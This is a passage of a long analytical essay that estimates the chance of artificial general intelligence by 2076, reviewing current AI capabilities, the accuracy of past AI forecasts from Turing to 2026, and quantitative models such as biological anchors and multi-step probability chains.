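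AI companies also report that their systems are taking on more of their research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up.

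A company that sells AI has an interest in reporting such progress, and "leads" is a vague word. But a generous definition can't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months unless the definition changed during that time.

### What is still missing

Today's AI comes closest to meeting Shlegeris's loose definition. It is far from the breadth that LEAP's definition requires, and HLMI and FAOL also require physical work.

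The best-documented gap is in work whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such work too. On test design, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects these trends to remain hard to establish because every measurement depends on someone's opinion of the result.

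Learning on the job is harder to measure and may matter more. Patel remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A new human editor makes poor choices in the first week, hears what the client disliked and is much better by the third month. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities of this kind and are less productive as a result. A newcomer can do METR's tasks from written instructions, so a rising time horizon shows little about whether this gap is closing.

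METR's results also don't show whether AI could work reliably for months. A system with a 99% chance of getting through each working day without a serious mistake has about a 55% chance of getting through sixty days. If the daily chance is 95%, the sixty-day chance is under 5%. Human workers usually notice and repair their mistakes, so how often an AI's mistakes go uncorrected matters most. METR does not report horizons at 99% reliability, because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

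AI is further behind in physical work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to control robots to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is still a forecast, and folding laundry in a tidy room is much easier than replacing the pipes in an old house.

Cost could also keep a capable system from meeting some of the definitions. Patel notes that by the end of August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day. At Shlegeris's $100 an hour, that would buy almost nine working days of a person's time. The agents may well do more work than that, but the spending figure alone doesn't show whether they do.

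### Does progress in AI research lead to everything else?

Patel accepts that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and still expects it to surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI is becoming extremely good at problems whose solutions can be checked.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems, because a researcher can train a model and see whether its loss is lower.
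3. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
4. Automated researchers will then fit as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.
5. Better learning methods are useful in every field, so the systems they build will be general.

The last step has good historical support. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for writing and images too. Patel also thinks AI research suits machines better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling many conjectures gives them only some of it. An AI company is happy with any method that makes training more efficient, even if nobody knows why it works.

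The second step is more doubtful. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning a vague aim into something measurable that a model can't exploit. METR's results on test design support Wu, since the models failed at almost exactly that task. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificial generation, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

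This answer works for pretraining, where the goal is to lower the loss, but less well for an AI that has to run a hospital department. Such an AI could score higher every year on a measure of how fast it learns video games without getting any better at running the department. The argument is therefore fairly strong support for faster AI research and much weaker support for AGI by 2030. Patel's case for AGI by 2076 needs only a small part of the argument to be right.

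Erdil's median year for full automation is about a decade later than Patel's date. Metacast's 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives his reason for expecting slower change. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed more than extra horsepower. Farming, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, people moved to cities, and each change made the others more useful. Very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger transformation. This counts against a sudden leap from clever software to an automated economy, but it gives no reason to think the other changes would take fifty years, and the thirty years in the title is within that period.

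In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They may be right about the effects, but that wouldn't make AGI much less likely by 2076, because none of the main definitions requires that anyone use it.

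Slow adoption could delay AGI indirectly, because AI may have to work in hospitals, courts and schools to learn what their staff know. The chasm bears on AGI more directly. If it reflects a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach, further progress in mathematics and coding would not bring AI much closer to AGI. If it only reflects where companies have put their effort so far, it should narrow once they train AI for other work.

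### What would have to stop, and for how long?

AGI could fail to arrive by 2076 even if AI keeps improving at everything it now does well. It would be enough for one essential ability to stay out of reach. Suppose AGI in the intellectual sense needs AI to master open-ended work, learning on the job and long-term reliability, and each has an 80% chance of being solved by 2076. If the three are independent, the chance of solving all of them is

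0.8³ ≈ 51%.

If each of the three problems independently has an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three is 51%. At 90% each, it is 73%. HLMI also requires physical work, which lowers these figures to 41% and 66%. The problems are probably not independent, however, because a system that learned well from experience would also become more reliable and have better judgement. This raises the chance of solving all three, but it also means that failure to find a good way to learn from experience could prevent progress on all of them.

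The claim could also fail if progress slowed, but it would have to slow a great deal. The most pessimistic of the common figures is OpenAI's 12 minutes at 80% success. If AGI requires the same reliability on tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must become 10,000 times as long, which takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings. Those would take four years at METR's latest rate, and about thirteen at one doubling a year. To miss 2076, the doubling time would have to average more than three years and nine months, over twelve times METR's current figure. This calculation shows only how much of a slowdown fifty years allows, since a year-long horizon might still not be AGI and later doublings could be harder.

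A complete standstill, like an agreed halt, would have to last more than 36 years to push Erdil's median year past 2076. OpenAI's two years of little progress in pretraining show that stalls happen, but also that companies with money and a strong motive look for ways out of them. In March 2025, Patel gave a 10–20% chance to a stagnation of fifty years or more. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025) attributes almost all of that probability to the risk that deep learning is the wrong approach.

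That risk is lower after the results of 2026, though how much lower is a matter of judgement. One way to judge this is to ask how much more likely such results were if AGI is coming by 2076 than if it is not. An estimate that starts at the 41% given by Laplace's rule passes 50% if the results were about one and a half times as likely, and rises to about 68% if they were three times as likely. An estimate that starts at the 12% that follows from Davidson's cautious figures passes 50% only if they were more than seven times as likely.

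A factor of one and a half is easy to defend, because in most futures where AGI is more than fifty years away, we would not expect machines in 2026 to be proving the Riemann hypothesis and leading a quarter of the research at the company that built them. A factor of seven is harder to defend, because some of those futures look just like the present. In them, AI masters every task whose results a computer can check, and the companies grow rich from it, but the rest of human work needs something that nobody finds for half a century.

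## How well have earlier forecasts done?

At least two well-known fifty-year forecasts of human-like machines are now old enough to check. The mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1950, and the other came from a 1972 poll of computer scientists. Both gave dates that were too early. Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Turing's forecast of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also expected that, by the end of the century, a person could speak of machines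 thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

A machine could win this game and still be far from AGI, since five minutes of conversation tests only a small part of intellectual work. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field, but gave no date.

Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and spent much of the paper answering objections. He supported his view with two analogies, which he called "recitations tending to produce belief". One compares a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing, and perhaps a machine could be built in which one idea sets off many. The other compares a mind to an onion. Whenever we explain a mental ability mechanically, we decide it wasn't the real mind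 and peel it away, and we may find nothing left at the centre. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

He also made a rough calculation. He guessed that playing the game well would take no more than a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working every day for fifty years could write

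60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits,

provided they never threw anything away. This shows that fifty years might be enough if somebody knew what to write. Turing preferred a quicker method, which was to build a simple machine and teach it as one teaches a child.

In 2000, an ordinary home computer could store many times the billion binary digits (125 megabytes) that Turing had forecast. But no program could yet play the imitation game to his standard, and anyone who spoke of thinking machines could still expect an argument. Language models reached that standard in the mid-2020s, about twenty-five years late, by learning from examples.

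The wait was therefore about one and a half times as long as Turing predicted. If a forecast made now of AGI in 2059 is too early by the same proportion, AGI would still arrive by the end of 2076.

### The optimism of the 1960s

The best-known failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the forecast to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960. By either deadline, 1980 or 1985, machines could do very little of the work that people did.

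Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of manual work and in services that involve meeting customers. This defence only partly succeeds. Comparative advantage depends on relative ability, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do every job, just as a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time operating. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

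Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, when he expected a machine far cleverer than any person.

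Some of the most extreme quotations from this period are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

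### The poll of 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. One question asked how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie showed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives percentages from another paper of 1973:

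| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the poll's methods, including whether Michie ran it.

In 1972, about 59% of the specialists who responded expected human-level AI within fifty years, as many people do now. They were wrong, and the 42% who chose more than fifty years were right, because no computer had the general intelligence of an adult in 2022.

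The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between a forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If we treat 59% as the group's probability, its score is 0.59² ≈ 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50%. But a good forecaster who gives events a 59% chance should still be wrong about 41% of the time. We also can't tell how confident anyone was, because the poll doesn't seem to have recorded this.

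How far off the forecast was depends on the definition of AGI. If Nvidia's chief executive was right to say in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the people who chose fifty years were wrong by at most a few years. By the stricter definitions, AGI has still not arrived.

AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, where the usual wait was thirty to forty years. Because the survey offered so few options, someone who expected to wait thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, specialists as a group were much more cautious than Simon or Good.

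According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster. The bold, unfulfilled promises about human-level machines therefore belong to one long period, from 1956 to 1973, and were not repeated every decade.

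### Is AGI always a few decades away?

People often complain that experts have always put AGI about twenty years ahead, close enough to attract money but too far off for anyone to check. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this complaint. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

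Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor thought AI was 50% likely if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a group. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions*, an online post about the data, worried that using only a group's median loses information. In Michie's poll, for example, the median doesn't show that 42% expected to wait longer than fifty years.

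Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. This was the most common range for both groups, so the complaint has some truth, but about two-thirds of all predictions fell outside it.

The similarity between experts' and non-experts' forecasts is more worrying, because it suggests that the experts didn't use their knowledge of the field or that it didn't help. The experts also disagreed widely, often by fifty years. If one expert says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor performance to a lack of feedback, since people who predict AGI may never find out whether they were right, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day.

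They also compared the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the rest of the data, and found a similar pattern. This shows less than it seems to, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. No prediction could yet have come true, and only those that named too early a date could be proved wrong.

Another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 (22%) had named a date within five years of their expected death, so the law failed. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait in a later version of the data. If people were fitting AI into their remaining years, older people would have predicted much shorter waits. Many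 people do expect AI within their lifetimes, but that ordinarily follows from predicting it within a few decades.

The data have limits because they draw heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from the same project and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search among machine-learning researchers might have found a different pattern.

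If forecasts always put AGI the same number of years away, the predicted date would move one year later every year. I. J. Good's predicted date moved later even faster than that in the 1960s. In surveys of AI researchers since 2016, however, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed near 2060 for six years and then moved earlier, to 2047.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

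In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. That was slightly later than in the previous year's survey, which gave a wait of 27 years, or until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In September 2026, less than two years after the 2024 survey, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

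A median year of 2054 implies that success in 2026 was very unlikely, though not impossible. If the chance was the same every year, a median wait of thirty years means a yearly chance of about 2.3%, and a chance of about 4% of success within the 21 months it actually took.

The experts on the LEAP panel came closer. In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered a similar question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. They were right to think it likely by then, but if the yearly chance was constant, their forecast implied only about a 6% chance of its happening within a year. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive,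 was one of the few who predicted the result, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd scored many other forecasts from the previous eighteen months, and this table shows some of the clearest misses. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances unusually fast. Revenue figures are annualised, meaning that a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve.

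| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
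| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though their forecasts would have been about right if "six months" were read as six to eighteen months. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

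Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

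*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about the institute's own tournament. In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies, and 38 of the questions now have answers. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance.

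People who follow AI closely have sometimes done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people. Most followed an AI newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. They were close on a test of machine-learning research, too low on a test of cybersecurity, and too high on a test of fixing real software faults. They expected three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

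Famous individuals have often been too optimistic. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win the Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and one of the grades is debatable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The ledger marks this as a failure because the number of radiologists went up, which measures employment more than ability.

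### Short misses and long forecasts

Researchers' forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late, but this is weak evidence that their AGI forecasts are also too late. A milestone they expected in 2054 can be scored in 2026 only if it came early. If another milestone on the same list takes until 2090, that error can't be counted for decades. The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined had the opposite bias, since they could only be too early.

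Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem, because the result can be higher or lower than the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark questions were of this kind, and forecasters still underestimated AI. In the same tournament, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million. People may be too cautious about software and too hopeful about technologies that need expensive equipment, which would be a reason to treat forecasts about robots with care. But a few questions on each side are not enough to establish this pattern.

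Accuracy about the next year is also a poor guide to who is right about the distant future. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on the risks humanity faces by 2100.

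One reason is that people who agree about benchmark results can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ less over how fast scores will rise than over how much we can infer about AGI from a high score. When AI reaches 94% on FrontierMath years early, Erdil can accept the result and still doubt that it brings the automation of ordinary jobs much closer.

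Faster progress can also bring forward the expected date of AGI without raising the chance that it arrives within fifty years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that today's methods lead to AGI in about 2050 and a 40% chance that they meet an obstacle that lasts beyond 2076. If progress is then twice as fast as expected, the date in the first case moves from 2050 to 2038, but the chance of AGI by 2076 stays at 60% unless the speed is also evidence against the obstacle. It may well be some evidence, but the forecaster has to argue for that separately.

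The recent misses are therefore a good reason to doubt the argument that AGI won't arrive by 2076 because progress is slow. They are weaker evidence against the view that AI will progress rapidly on some tasks but take much longer on the rest.

### Do the early failures still count?

The failure of early forecasts is largely the same evidence as the absence of AGI so far. The 41% from Laplace's rule already takes into account seventy years without AGI, so lowering it again because Simon and Good were wrong would count most of that history twice.

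The failed forecasts help show how much weight an expert's opinion deserves. In 1972, 59% of the specialists expected human-level AI within fifty years, and it didn't arrive. If today's researchers are just as likely to make that prediction when it is false, then hearing it from one of them should multiply the odds that it is true by at most 1/0.59, or about 1.7, even if all of them would make it when it is true. That would raise a probability of 41% to 54%. Hearing it from a hundred researchers would add much less than a hundred times as much evidence, because they have seen the same results and read the same papers.

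This limit is probably too strict, because today's forecasters have much better evidence. The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s had seen programs play simple games and prove simple theorems. Some believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and many thought it would take only a few years to learn how people think. Today's forecasters can study systems that already do part of the work that artificial general intelligence would do.

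Some obstacles that early sceptics identified have also gone. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight among the tasks that were unusually hard for computers. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which no single part had a simple, describable job. Neural networks now do both tasks and fit that description well, although they run on ordinary computers. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the weaknesses of the AI methods of the time. Those criticisms explain why the early forecasts failed, but they apply much less to systems that learn.

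Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimistic forecasts of the 1960s if he had spent fewer than fifteen hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than forty hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon. He can't be sure, because he knows what happened next. But if he is right, the evidence available in the 1960s already gave good reason for doubt, and the optimists could have avoided their mistake.

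One part of that mistake is still easy to make. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called it the "first-step fallacy": people see a simple program work and assume that a truly intelligent one will follow from it. Chess programs improved until they could beat any human player, but this did not make them any better at other work, such as running a shop. The argument that AI will soon master all intellectual work because it has mastered problems with checkable answers has the same form. It is stronger now because the same models that prove theorems can also write letters and analyse contracts, but the early failures show that it still needs a reason to expect success at some tasks to extend to the rest.

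## Is a detailed calculation more reliable than an informal judgement?

Simon, Good and most of the researchers in later surveys estimated when AGI would arrive without a detailed calculation. A detailed model replaces that one large guess with several smaller ones and a rule for combining them. There is little evidence that such models predict the date of AGI better than the informal judgement of well-informed people, and correcting one or two inputs can move the estimated date by a decade or more. The advantage of a model is that other people can see which assumptions produced the estimate and change them.

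### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that treated the arrival of AGI as a question about computing power. Her "biological anchors" model works in four steps:

1. Guess how much computing power it would take to train an AGI. Cotra made several guesses from biology. One started from the computing power of the human brain, another from all the calculations that animals' nervous systems have performed in the course of evolution. She averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.
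2. Project how much computing power companies will buy, from how fast their spending grows and how fast chips get cheaper.
3. Project how far better algorithms will stretch that computing power. A method that trains the same model with half the calculations counts as a doubling. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives what forecasters call effective compute.
4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the amount from step 1.

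The median was about 2053. Scott Alexander reviewed the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of it held up. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, and so roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they have improved by about 200%, roughly tripling each year. Over ten years, the first rate makes a given chip 14 times as useful, and the second 59,000 times.

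With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year when Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train, and AGI seemed to need something like 10¹² times as many. At a constant rate of growth, closing that gap takes

12/log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12/log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

The slower rate gives 2042 in this simplified version. Cotra's date was later because the full model allows spending growth to slow and gives some weight to much larger requirements.

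Cotra wrote that she spent less time on the figure for algorithms than on any other input. It came mainly from one study, which found that image-recognition programs in 2019 needed 44 times less computing power than in 2012 to reach the same score, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because AGI is a much broader goal than recognising pictures, but even the study's rate would have been far too slow. Later research showed that algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster on the hardest ones.

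Most critics looked for the problem elsewhere. They attacked the stranger anchors, such as the one from evolution, but Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, because the high and low ones cancel out. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer, warning that a complicated-looking model may depend on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was the falling price of chips and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. The model was therefore too confident, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

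Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Davidson, who had earlier worked out the base rates for AGI, published a version of her calculation in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

Alexander concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, judging by other people's forecasts. Her growth rate was wrong, but we can't check her date yet because AGI hasn't arrived by the stricter definitions. Every version of the model has a median before 2076, so its largest known error didn't change the conclusion that AGI is likely within fifty years.

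### A chain of ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that would all have to happen for AGI to transform the economy by 2043. It estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
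| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A delay that AI itself advises or causes doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The target is demanding, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be in use on a large scale. AGI in the intellectual sense doesn't need the steps for robots and mass production, and without them the product is 1.4%.

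The lowest figure comes from a calculation by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimated that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years. In AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo recalls that the pair's median estimate of the cost of running such an AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was "way off".

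But the cost estimate isn't the only reason the result is so low. If we treat the first three steps as certain, the other seven still multiply to only 10%. Ten steps at 80% each give

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

and ten at 90% give 35%. For ten equal steps to make an event as likely as not, each has to have a probability of about 93%. Somebody who says 80% where the evidence supports 90% is only slightly too cautious about each step, but ends up with less than a third of the right answer. If we halve the chance of failure at every step in the table, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, the result rises from 0.4% to 12%.

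Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer two objections to it.

One objection is that a chain describes a single route. A route with five steps at 80% each has a 33% chance of succeeding. With two independent routes like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%, and with three it is 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic, because "researchers invent the algorithms" covers any algorithm. This answers the objection well for most of the table, but less well for the second step. An AI that took fifteen years to learn surgery, as people do, could still replace surgeons afterwards, since its owners could copy it. That route is too slow for a 2043 deadline but not for a 2076 one.

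The other objection is that people forget how much more likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is fairly easy, so that each of ten steps has a 95% chance, or hard, so that each has a 65% chance. The average for a single step is 80%, but the chance of all ten is

(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰)/2 ≈ 31%,

nearly three times the 11% that we get by multiplying the averages. After nine successes we are almost certainly in the easy case, and the tenth step deserves 94%.

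Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They point out that success at one step can also make a later one harder. A country that sees a rival about to build AGI has more reason to start a war, and workers who fear for their jobs have more reason to demand regulation. So conditioning doesn't always raise the estimated probability, and whether they did enough of it is a matter of judgement at every step.

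The paper is not an argument against AGI by 2076, because its authors expect a much higher probability after 2043 and call AGI likely. A war that delays AGI by ten years would make a forecast of AGI by 2043 wrong but might not affect one for 2076. The choice of steps matters even more over fifty years. If AGI in the intellectual sense needs only the first three steps, and each has a 90% chance by 2076, the probability of AGI is 73%. If it needs all ten, at 90% each, the probability is 35%. The forecast can therefore be above or below 50% with the same estimate for each step, depending on how many steps are included.

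### Extrapolating from programming

The AI Futures Project published a third kind of model in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*. It forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any programming the company's best engineer could do, faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon was long enough for such a system.

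The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The model gave substantial weight to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months,

after which the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. If every doubling takes four and a half months, a horizon of 15 minutes grows in the same 45 months to 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

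In June 2025 the physicist titotal published a long critique of the model. According to AI Futures Notes, titotal objected that the accelerating curve had little theoretical or empirical support, that many other curves fit the same data, and that the model gave implausible results when run backwards. The backward results were largely due to a programming error, and fixing it moved the median back nine months. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic had found moved the median on Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

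The team kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it deserved more than the 45% weight they gave it. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to think the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. It doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

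The team revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They were now forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. They shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

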